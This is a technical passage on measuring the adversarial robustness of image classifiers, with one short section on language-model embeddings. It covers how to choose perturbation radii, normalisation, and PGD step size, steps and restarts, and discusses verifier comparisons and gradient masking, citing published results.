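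The choice of norm accounts for part of the gap. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that a perturbation of fixed size per pixel has a Euclidean length that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. At 1/255, the longest allowed perturbation has length 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.52 for an ImageNet image. Benz and colleagues also attacked their networks with a Euclidean limit of 0.25 for every dataset. Compared with the attack at 1/255, accuracy rose from 1.24% to 30.44% for the ImageNet ResNet18 without batch normalisation, but fell from 70.47% to 51.30% for the CIFAR-10 VGG11. Much of the extra fragility that ImageNet models seem to have at 1/255 comes from allowing perturbations with seven times the Euclidean length.

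### Floor and ceiling

If every model scores near zero at a given radius, the scores can't distinguish one model from another, which is called a floor effect. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255, and it would still be at 0.0% if further training tripled the flip radius of every image from 0.5/255 to 1.5/255. The measurement also depends on a handful of images near the floor. The lowest figure in the table, 0.14%, corresponds to 70 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or one or two images in a subset of 1,000.

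A radius can also be too small. If it is far below nearly every image's flip radius, the attack changes almost no predictions, and the robustness curve nearly matches the clean accuracy curve. The useful radii are close to many images' flip radii, so a modest change in the model affects whether the attack succeeds on many images.

Huang and colleagues tried five L-infinity radii on all 42 encoders and kept 0.375/255, because at larger radii the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell toward zero for most encoders. The table gives the median share with 10 and with 100 steps of PGD.

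| Radius | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25/255 | 66.69% | 56.05% |
| 0.375/255 | 48.71% | 33.89% |
| 0.5/255 | 33.35% | 17.80% |
| 0.75/255 | 15.13% | 4.68% |
| 1/255 | 6.15% | 1.32% |

Differences between attacks shrink near the floor, as do differences between models. The two columns are about 16 points apart at 0.5/255 but only 5 points apart at 1/255, where the weaker attack already succeeds on nearly every input. Someone who checked only at 1/255 could conclude that PGD-10 is strong enough for these models, even though it misses many adversarial examples at 0.5/255.

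### The radii in common use

Researchers choose the radii for adversarially trained image models by convention. Croce and colleagues follow earlier work in using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The usual radius for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, is 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used. A change of that size is 76 grey levels and plainly visible. The radius is defensible because MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or pure white, and a black pixel lightened by 0.3 is still darker than a white pixel darkened by 0.3.

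These radii suit models trained with perturbations of the same size. For ordinary models, researchers use much smaller radii, generally 1/255 or less on colour photographs. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed several ordinary models through training, using a radius of 0.0025 (0.64/255) for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and 0.03 for MNIST. The MNIST radius is twelve times the CIFAR-10 radius but a tenth of the usual MNIST radius for adversarially trained models.

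Language models need a different scale. An attacker can't change text by a small amount, so Fahradyan and colleagues perturbed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts each piece of text. They used a radius of 0.01 for a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare and 0.001 for Pythia 160M, which was trained on a large and varied text collection.

Embedding values have no fixed range like the 0 to 1 of pixels, so neither radius can be interpreted without knowing the typical size of the embeddings and how sensitive the model is to changes in them. Under attack, the small GPT kept 59.38% of its next-token predictions and Pythia kept 6.64%, even though Pythia's radius was ten times smaller.

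### Before or after normalisation

Most image pipelines subtract a mean from every pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the network sees the image. If the attack runs on these normalised values, its radius is in units of standard deviations, and the radius on the 0 to 1 scale is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}} = \sigma \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{normalised}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, often a little above 0.2.

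A radius is easy to misread when the images have been normalised. Galloway and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 images that they had normalised to unit variance. Since the standard deviation was 0.2, their radius was about 0.006, or 1.5/255, on the 0 to 1 scale, where 0.03 would be about 8/255. Their ordinary eight-layer VGG network without batch normalisation kept 52.9% accuracy under this attack. Anyone who took the radius for 8/255 would conclude that this network is more robust than the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

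A single paper can report radii on two scales. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give their attack radii as a percentage of the pixel range but their training radii in normalised units, which a reader has to multiply by 0.2 to get a fraction of that range. Some pipelines rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 16/255.

Normalisation usually divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, so a single radius in normalised units corresponds to a slightly different pixel radius in each channel. The bounds for clipping to valid values must change too, because black and white are no longer at 0 and 1. The simplest safeguard is to make normalisation the model's first layer and run the attack on raw pixels.

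### Radii below one grey level

An 8-bit image stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. When these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, any two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some value, so a box with a radius below 1/255 around one image contains no other 8-bit image. This applies to the radius of 0.0025 that Fahradyan and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples that an attack finds there exist only as floating-point numbers in memory.

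Saving such an example to an image file changes it, because each pixel is rounded to the nearest grey level. At a radius of 0.375/255, rounding restores the original image exactly. At 0.0025, a shift of 0.64 grey levels rounds up to a full level, so the saved image lies outside the radius. When the radius is a whole number of grey levels, rounding keeps the image within the radius, but the rounded image may no longer fool the model, so an evaluator who cares about saved files has to run the model on it again.

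The argument is weaker for networks that resize their input. Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, so changing one stored pixel by one level can change an input value by a fraction of a level. Editing a real image file can therefore produce some perturbations smaller than 1/255, but not all of them.

A measurement at a radius below one grey level is therefore a poor model of someone tampering with image files. It is still a valid measurement of the network, because true robust accuracy is defined over all points in the box, including those an image file can't store. For an ordinary ImageNet model, a radius this small may be the only way to keep measured robust accuracy from falling to about zero.

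### Reading a curve over several radii

No single radius suits every model or every stage of training, so it is safer to measure robust accuracy at several radii and report the whole curve. The curve's value at radius 0 is the clean accuracy. The radius where the curve falls to half that value is the median flip radius of the correctly classified images, and the area under the curve is the average flip radius of all images, counting misclassified ones as 0. When the curve comes from an attack, the median and the average are upper bounds on the true values.

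Interpolating between the rows of Huang and colleagues' measurements suggests that, for a typical encoder in their pool, half of the correctly classified images flip within a radius of about 0.37/255 under PGD-10 and about 0.28/255, little more than a quarter of a grey level, under PGD-100.

Measuring at a single radius can miss differences between the curves of different checkpoints. The next table gives made-up robust accuracies for three checkpoints with the same clean accuracy.

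| Radius | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25/255 | 60% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.5/255 | 30% | 60% | 37% |
| 1/255 | 8% | 30% | 17% |
| 2/255 | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Between A and B, every flip radius has doubled, so B's value at each radius equals A's at half that radius. Between A and C, a tenth of all test images have become immune at every radius in the table, and the rest have not changed. Measured only at 8/255, C has gained 10 points and B nothing, whereas at 0.5/255 alone, B has gained 30 points and C only 7. A flat tail like C's is also suspect in an ordinary model, because it may only mean that the attack makes no progress on those images.

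Rankings of models can reverse for the same reason. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues is much more accurate than an ordinary model under attack at radius 8/255, but the ordinary model is more accurate on clean images. Their accuracy curves must cross somewhere between radius 0 and 8/255, so an evaluation at a small enough radius would rank the ordinary model first.

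Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, at six radii. At 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 points of accuracy and LLaVA lost 8.4. At 16/255, Llama lost 6.6 and LLaVA lost 10.6. With 500 questions and a sampling error of 3 to 4 points, those two gaps are weak evidence of a difference between the models. At 128/255 the gap is too large to be chance, with LLaVA losing 20.0 points and Llama 5.4. But Llama had less accuracy to lose, since it started at 42.8% on clean images and LLaVA started at 87.4%. LLaVA still answered more questions correctly at every radius where both figures are available, which is a reason to plot accuracy as well as the drop.

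Their results also include a rise in Llama's accuracy from 33.0% at 8/255 to 36.2% at 16/255. True robust accuracy never rises with the radius, so the increase must come from the attack or from chance. An evaluator can prevent such increases by counting an image as broken at every radius above the one where the attack first succeeded. This also saves computation, because only images that survived need attacking again.

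The flip-radius estimate is a quick way to pick radii for a series of checkpoints. It takes one gradient per image if only the runner-up class is considered, and a few hundred images tested at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint are enough to show where most flip radii lie. The chosen radii should span that range and stay the same for the whole run. Spacing them by a constant factor makes the curves easy to compare. With radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 grey levels, for example, doubling every flip radius shifts the curve of accuracy against radius by exactly one place. Adding the conventional radius for the dataset takes little extra computation and allows a comparison with published models, even if an ordinary model has zero accuracy there throughout training.

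## How many steps, what step size and how many restarts are enough?

After choosing a radius, an evaluator has to set the step size α, the number of steps T and the number of random starts R. Poor values make the model look more robust than it is, while more steps or restarts take more time. An image that survives takes T × R gradient computations. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survived a single run of 20 steps, the attack would compute 200,000 gradients, the same number as four epochs of ordinary training. A run of 1,000 steps would compute the same number as 200 epochs.

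### Crossing the box

Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, so T steps move it by at most Tα. From the centre of the box, a value has to travel ε to reach a face. From a random start, it may begin next to one face when the best perturbation lies at the other, 2ε away. To reach every point of the box from any start, an attack needs

$$T\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$$

An attack whose steps are too short in total to reach the worst point is weak even on a linear model, where that point is a corner of the L-infinity ball. Suppose the search starts at a random point and the total step length Tα equals ε. Half of the input values reach the correct face and the rest stop before it, so the average value ends only 0.75ε from the centre in the right direction. The loss rises by about three quarters as much as it would with a single FGSM step.

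*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports such a failure on tables of cybersecurity data, where ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM on both datasets. Ten steps of 0.01 move a value by at most 0.1, so at a radius of 0.3 they cannot reach the faces of the L-infinity ball, which FGSM reaches in one step. PGD grew stronger with each increase in step size and overtook FGSM at a step of about 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to images, although the paper treats the problem as specific to normalised tables. Its remedy is a step of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, which is just large enough to reach every face from the centre but too small to do so from a random start.

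The CIFAR-10 training attack of Mądry and colleagues also falls slightly short of crossing the whole box. Its seven steps of 2/255 cover at most 14 grey levels, and the box at radius 8/255 is 16 wide. Their model kept 50.0% accuracy under this attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of the same size, but the longer reach may not explain the whole drop, because extra steps also let the search correct its direction.

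A step can also be too large. At α = 2ε, every step puts each value with a nonzero slope on one face or the other, so the search moves between corners and never tests the inside of the box. More generally, once a value has touched a face, it can only stop at points a whole number of steps from that face. With a step of ε/4 there are nine such points, including the two faces, and with ε/10 there are 21. That is why the search in the two-input example kept stepping over the bend. If the loss is linear throughout the box, overshooting does no harm, because the worst point is a corner.

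### Common rules for the step size

The table compares four rules. For the last one it assumes 20 steps.

| Rule | Step at ε = 8/255 | Steps to cross the box at 8/255 | Step at ε = 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε/4 | 2/255 | 8 | 0.25/255 |
| ε/10 | 0.8/255 | 20 | 0.1/255 |
| 2/255 at every radius | 2/255 | 8 | 2/255 |
| 2.5ε/T | 1/255 | 16 | 0.125/255 |

Mądry and colleagues used the last rule, with 100 steps, when they attacked their models at many radii. The steps then always add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the box and still move along its surface. A step size of 2/255 equals ε/4 at the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but it can be too large at a smaller one. At a radius of 1/255 it equals 2ε, so the attack can only visit corners of the box.

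Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, compared step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they attacked an ordinary model and two adversarially trained ones, with 150 steps per run, and plotted the best of ten runs for each step size. For the L-infinity norm, ε/10 worked best on average. Even ε/75 covers 2ε, the full width of the box, in 150 steps, so the differences between the six settings reflect their speed and precision.

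The setting that works best on average can work poorly on a particular model. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 defence whose scores were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanished. After they divided the scores by a million, PGD with a step of ε/10 left 12.9% robust accuracy, and a step of ε/2 left 2.5%.

In their Auto-PGD paper, Croce and Hein tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. A step size of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. The two results come from different models and slightly different attacks, so we can't tell from them whether ε/4 or ε/10 is better. Any step size from ε/10 to ε/4 is a sensible default.

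### Auto-PGD's shrinking step

Auto-PGD is the version of PGD in which Croce and Hein removed the choice of step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at points that depend only on T. With 100 steps, the checks come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
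- The attack kept its step size at the last check and has not found a higher loss since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The first condition detects a search that alternates between two points, because only every other step raises the loss. A cycle of three rises and one fall can pass that test, but it never produces a new highest loss, so the second condition detects it. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the box with large steps before it refines the best point.

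Croce and Hein gave Auto-PGD and six fixed-step variants the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models, but the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the momentum variant with step size ε/4. They also found that the loss under a fixed step levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence that a fixed-step attack is strong.

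### What restarts add

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that one start may be enough. They tested five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss dipped between the points where the runs ended, so PGD had found many separate maxima with similar loss.

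This gives only probabilistic evidence about the global maximum. If PGD climbed to a much higher peak from a share p of the box, 100,000 starts would all miss it with probability $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.003%. For those images, any much higher peak therefore probably attracts PGD from less than 0.003% of the box. Such a peak is easy to imagine in 3,072 dimensions. For example, if PGD found it only when 30 particular pixel values started in the correct half of their range, about one start in a billion would succeed. Mądry and colleagues only conjecture that attacks using gradients will not find much better maxima.

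Restarts can also help when an image's final losses are bunched together. If they cluster around the value where the model's answer changes, some runs will fool the model and others won't. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, 20 runs of 40 steps lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, and 20 runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. The next table, from the step-size paper by Croce and Hein, gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images after 1, 10 and 100 runs of 150 steps.

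| Model | Radius | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 56.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 24.3% | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3/255 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.2 | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.35 | 32.1% | 19.3% | 13.8% |

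At 1/255, 99 extra runs lowered measured accuracy by half a point. At 0.35 on MNIST, just beyond the model's training radius of 0.3, they lowered it by 18 points. As with the CIFAR-10 model at small radii, extra runs made little difference for an ordinary model for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. Ten runs lowered its accuracy by at most 0.4 points at each of five radii from 0.25/255 to 1.25/255.

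Restarting the same attack many times can still miss adversarial examples that another attack finds. At 3/255 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 100 runs of PGD left 8.6% accuracy, while 100 runs of Croce and Hein's own attack, which looks for the nearest misclassified point, left 5.4%. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) found that five runs of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.36 points more than one run did on 17 robust CIFAR-100 models. A single run of their own attack, which mixes past gradients into each direction, matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of 64 models.

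### Stopping at a cycle

Researchers have long advised using 1,000 steps or more, because the attack succeeds on a few images only after many steps. Doldo and colleagues make this practical for fixed-step PGD by stopping at the first repeated point, which they detect by storing a short code for each perturbation. They tested the method on 12 robust models, starting from the original image and taking up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4.

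The speed-up was 10- to 20-fold in most cases, but it varied by model. The method needed about 90% fewer steps for four of the five ImageNet models and 42% fewer for the fifth. On CIFAR-10 it saved about 46% of the steps for one model and over 95% for two. On CIFAR-100 it saved over 95% for two models but under 2% for the other two, because most of their surviving images did not enter a cycle within 1,000 steps.

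Their step counts also show that late steps usually contribute little. On one ImageNet model, ConvNeXt-L, the images that broke took a median of 3 steps and a mean of 3.61. Given that mean, at most 2.6% of them can have needed more than 100 steps, which is equivalent to half a point of robust accuracy. The surviving images entered a cycle after a median of 82 steps, and once an image was cycling, more steps could not have changed its result.

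An evaluator can use the saved steps for restarts. With 500 steps per image on seven CIFAR models, restarting from a new random point whenever the attack entered a cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first cycle.

Doldo and colleagues also claim that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but their evidence for this is doubtful. On one CIFAR-10 model, they measured 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD after five runs of 100 steps, and 62.02% under their own method. Croce and Hein had reported 61.74% for a single run of Auto-PGD on the same model at the same radius. The large gap between the two Auto-PGD figures suggests a fault in the newer runs.

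### Watching when images break

Recording the whole path of the attack can show whether it had enough steps. Durgule (2026) did this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained one copy of the network ordinarily and two adversarially, at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, then measured robust accuracy using PGD-20 with a step size of ε/4 and three random starts.

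| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded single runs at radius 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss rose along similar paths for the two adversarially trained models and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. All the loss curves had levelled off before step 20. Durgule concludes that loss paths are a poor guide to robustness, since the two models' robust accuracies differ by 60 points at radius 0.2. But Durgule measured the losses at radius 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar paths are unsurprising.

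The cosine similarity between successive gradients was no better as a guide. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust model, trained at 0.2.

According to Durgule, the models differed most clearly in the step at which the attack first succeeded on each image. On the ordinary model, it mostly succeeded at the first step. On the model trained at 0.1, the first successes were spread over many steps, and on the model trained at 0.2, a large share of images survived all 20 steps. The two robust models can't differ much in this respect at this radius, though, because their accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images survived even three starts. These results come from one small network on one dataset.

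The distribution of first breaks is still useful for choosing T. If images are still breaking in the last few steps, the attack stopped too early. If the last break came long before the end, more steps of the same size will probably not help, although a smaller step or another start might.

### Doubling until the figure stops falling

The standard check is to strengthen the attack and see whether robust accuracy falls. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps until it levels off, then doubling the steps to confirm that it has. They note that the number of steps needed is generally proportional to the radius and inversely proportional to the step size.

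Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) attacked their own CIFAR-10 model in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The model's internal units start in random states, so the attack averages the gradient over five random draws at each step. With five restarts at 8/255, robust accuracy was 79.80% after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. Doubling from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, so the attack had nearly converged. Yet perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 cut the model's accuracy to 70.59%, which shows that the attack had missed many adversarial examples.

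Doubling T alone can be misleading. With a fixed step, the search may already be in a cycle, and then extra steps can't change anything. With a step of 2.5ε/T, doubling T halves the step, so the attack gets more precise but travels no farther. A more reliable check varies the settings separately:

1. Start with T = 20, α = ε/4 and one random start, on 1,000 test images.
2. Double T with α fixed, and repeat until robust accuracy stops falling.
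3. Halve α and double T together, so that the total travel stays the same.
4. Double the number of random starts.
5. If step 3 or 4 still breaks more than an image or two, keep the stronger setting and repeat.

Every run should use the same 1,000 images, so that each drop of 0.1 points reflects one more broken image rather than a difference between samples.

At a small radius the starting values usually pass this check, because most slopes keep their sign throughout the box. Eight steps of ε/4 are enough to move every pixel value to the side of the box its slope points to, which leaves the other 12 steps for the few values whose slopes change sign. Different starts then end near the same corner, which is why restarts gained so little at 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

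Whether a radius counts as small depends on the model. On the ImageNet encoders of Huang and colleagues, attacks with 100 steps succeeded on many more images than attacks with 10, even at a radius of 0.375/255. For networks like those, even a 100-step result needs checking against a 200-step one.

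## How far can the measured robustness be trusted?

Robust accuracy under PGD is never lower than true robust accuracy, but the size of the gap is usually unknown. For a few small networks, a verifier has determined whether each test image has an adversarial example within the radius, and PGD failed to find one for 11% to 43% of the images that had one. On some other models, whose gradients are a poor guide for the attack, it missed nearly all such images.

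### PGD against the exact answer

Tjeng and colleagues attacked several networks with PGD and then ran their verifier on the same images. The four MNIST networks in the table share a design of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each was trained to keep a provable upper bound on the loss low at the listed radius. The first CIFAR-10 network has the same design, and the second is a residual network with 107,496 ReLU units. The last column gives the share of images that PGD failed to break, among those that the network classifies correctly and that have an adversarial example in the box.

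| Dataset | Radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | True error | Missed by PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

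The CIFAR-10 rows have ranges because the verifier reached its time limit of 20 minutes on some images.

PGD probably measures robust accuracy more reliably at small radii. Its estimate was 0.27 percentage points too high at a radius of 0.1 and 9.76 points too high at 0.4, where it gave 60.78% and the true value was 51.02%. Each radius was tested on a different network, so the radius may not be the only cause of the difference. But a larger radius lets more units switch on or off, which makes it harder for PGD to find the worst perturbation.

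Unlike most networks that people want to measure, these are small and were trained in a way that made them easy to verify. Of the 4,804 units in the MNIST design, only 121 on average could switch within the box at radius 0.1. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the same design on PGD examples instead, 546 could switch, and the verifier ran out of time on many more images. It placed the true error between 4.21% and 7.21%, while PGD measured 4.10%. PGD may therefore have found nearly all the breakable images on that network, or only a little over half.

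### Misses near the edge of the box

PGD mostly misses images whose flip radius is close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues sorted the MNIST test images by exact flip radius and attacked each one from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the flip radius was small, and its success rate dropped sharply as the flip radius approached ε.

The two-input example from earlier, which has a flip radius of 0.065, shows why. Once u has reached its limit of ε, the model errs only when v is in a stretch around the bend that is ε − 0.065 wide. At a radius of 0.07, the stretch is 0.005 wide, but PGD with a step of ε/4 moves v by 0.0175 at a time, so a random start found an error only 2 times in 7. At a radius of 0.1, the stretch is 0.035 wide and the step is 0.025, so PGD can't step over it.

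In a real network the misclassified region has thousands of dimensions, but it is also a sliver when the flip radius is just under ε, and few starting points lead into it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this with a network whose flip radii bunch just below ε, which would look robust under PGD at ε even though it isn't. They also found that, at the same flip radius, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for a larger ε.

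An evaluator can look for images that the attack likely counted as robust by mistake by also attacking at a slightly larger radius. Extra restarts are best used on images that survive at ε but break at 1.2ε.

### How close PGD gets to the worst margin

An attack can lead to the right verdict on an image without finding the worst point in the box. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compared the lowest margin that PGD reached, against one chosen wrong class, with the true minimum. The test used the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 57% clean accuracy. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average and found adversarial examples for 21 images at a radius of 0.01 and for 42 at 0.03, but its margins at these radii were on average 0.17 and 0.20 above the true minimum. The paper's own slower method, designed to find this minimum, came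 within 0.0005 and 0.003.

They count PGD as giving no bound when it finds no adversarial example, so the averages seem to cover only images that PGD broke. If so, PGD correctly showed that every image in those averages was not robust. The rule is harsh, because the margin at any point PGD visits is a valid upper bound on the minimum margin. An attack that stops at its first success would show the same kind of gap even if it could have found a lower margin.

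If the search finds a margin 0.2 above the true worst margin, it wrongly counts an image as robust only when the true worst margin lies between −0.2 and 0. Robust accuracy is therefore less sensitive to an imperfect search than the average worst margin or the average worst loss, and plots of those averages over training deserve more suspicion.

For larger networks, the only available check is usually a one-sided proof. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that one large family of proof methods can give. The smallest radius at which PGD broke an image was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius proved safe. Most of that gap may come from the proofs. On two small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such proof covered less than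 half the exact radius at which the label flips, so weak proofs alone can account for a factor of two.

### Gradient masking

In the cases described so far, PGD's search works but stops before it finds an adversarial example. Under gradient masking, the gradients don't lead to adversarial examples at all, so the measured robustness may be high even if the model has none.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly, always within the radius its designers had claimed. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy at a radius of 0.031, or about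 8/255.

They describe three ways in which a model's design can spoil its gradients.

**Non-smooth components.** Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of zeros and ones, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so an attack gets no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy at a radius of 0.031 under its designers' own attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the model's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

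Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, so the gradient changes from run to run. Averaging the gradient over ten runs at each attack step reduced accuracy to 0% at a radius of 0.031.

Gradients can shrink towards zero or blow up when they pass through a very long computation. PixelDefend has this problem because it first cleans the image by running a generative model many times. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by computing gradients as if the cleaning step changed nothing.

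An ordinary classifier has none of these defences, but it can develop similar problems by accident. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has the same effect as stochastic pruning if someone leaves it on during the attack. Rounding a network's internal values to a few levels to make it run faster removes the gradients that the attack follows, as thermometer encoding does.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without such a component. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked CIFAR-10 models in several ways, and the table gives their accuracy at a radius of 8/255. PGD took 25 steps of ε/10. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby points, and AutoAttack is the strictest of the four tests.

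| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with clipped weight updates | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| On FGSM examples, after a collapse | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

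The percentages are all multiples of half a point, so they probably come from about 200 images and have a sampling error of up to 3 or 4 points.

FGSM barely lowers the accuracy of the model in the fourth row, even though that model has no robustness. The model's loss rises steeply very close to each image and then falls again, so FGSM's single step of the full radius passes over the peak. PGD avoids this error by taking smaller steps. However, PGD overstates the robust accuracy of the Feature Scatter model by 28.5 points.

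The second row matters most for measuring ordinary training, because the only change from the usual procedure was a cap on the size of each weight update, a common way to keep training stable. The model had 11.5% robust accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Gomes does not explain the difference.

### When the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero

One kind of gradient masking can occur in an otherwise ordinary model that gives very confident answers, because of the cross-entropy loss and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

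Let $p_j$ be the probability that the softmax function gives to class j. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

The first term pushes the correct class's score down, and the rest push the other scores up. The probabilities add up to 1, so $1-p_y$ equals the sum of the other $p_j$, and the formula is the same as

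$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When the model is confident, $p_j$ is roughly $e^{-(z_y - z_j)}$. The largest of these is about $e^{-m}$, where m is the margin, so every entry of the gradient shrinks by about that factor as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the factor is about 1 in 22,000, and an attack that stepped along the raw gradient would hardly move. PGD uses only the signs of the entries, which don't depend on their size, so in exact arithmetic the shrinking does no harm.

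Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the representable numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Once the wrong classes' probabilities add up to less than half that gap, the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1 and $1-p_y$ to exactly 0, so the first term of the gradient disappears. This happens at a margin of about 17, though the exact point depends on how the software computes the softmax. The other terms remain because 32-bit arithmetic can represent very small numbers far more finely than numbers close to 1.

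PGD still moves after the correct class's term vanishes from the gradient, but in a worse direction. Suppose the model has two inputs, the gradient of the "dog" score is (1, 1), and the gradient of the correct "cat" score is (−2, 3). The dog gradient minus the cat gradient is (3, −2), so the best step raises the first input and lowers the second, which reduces the margin by 5 times the step size. Without the cat term, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so PGD raises both inputs and reduces the margin by only the step size.

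The remaining terms become zero when $p_j$ is too small to represent. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision is about 10^−38, which corresponds to a margin of 87. Most systems can store smaller numbers with fewer digits, down to about 10^−45, which raises the limit to about 104. The table shows the gradient of a model with one close rival class.

| Margin | Size of the gradient factor | What is left in 32-bit arithmetic |
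| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 × 10^−3 | Everything |
| 10 | 5 × 10^−5 | Everything |
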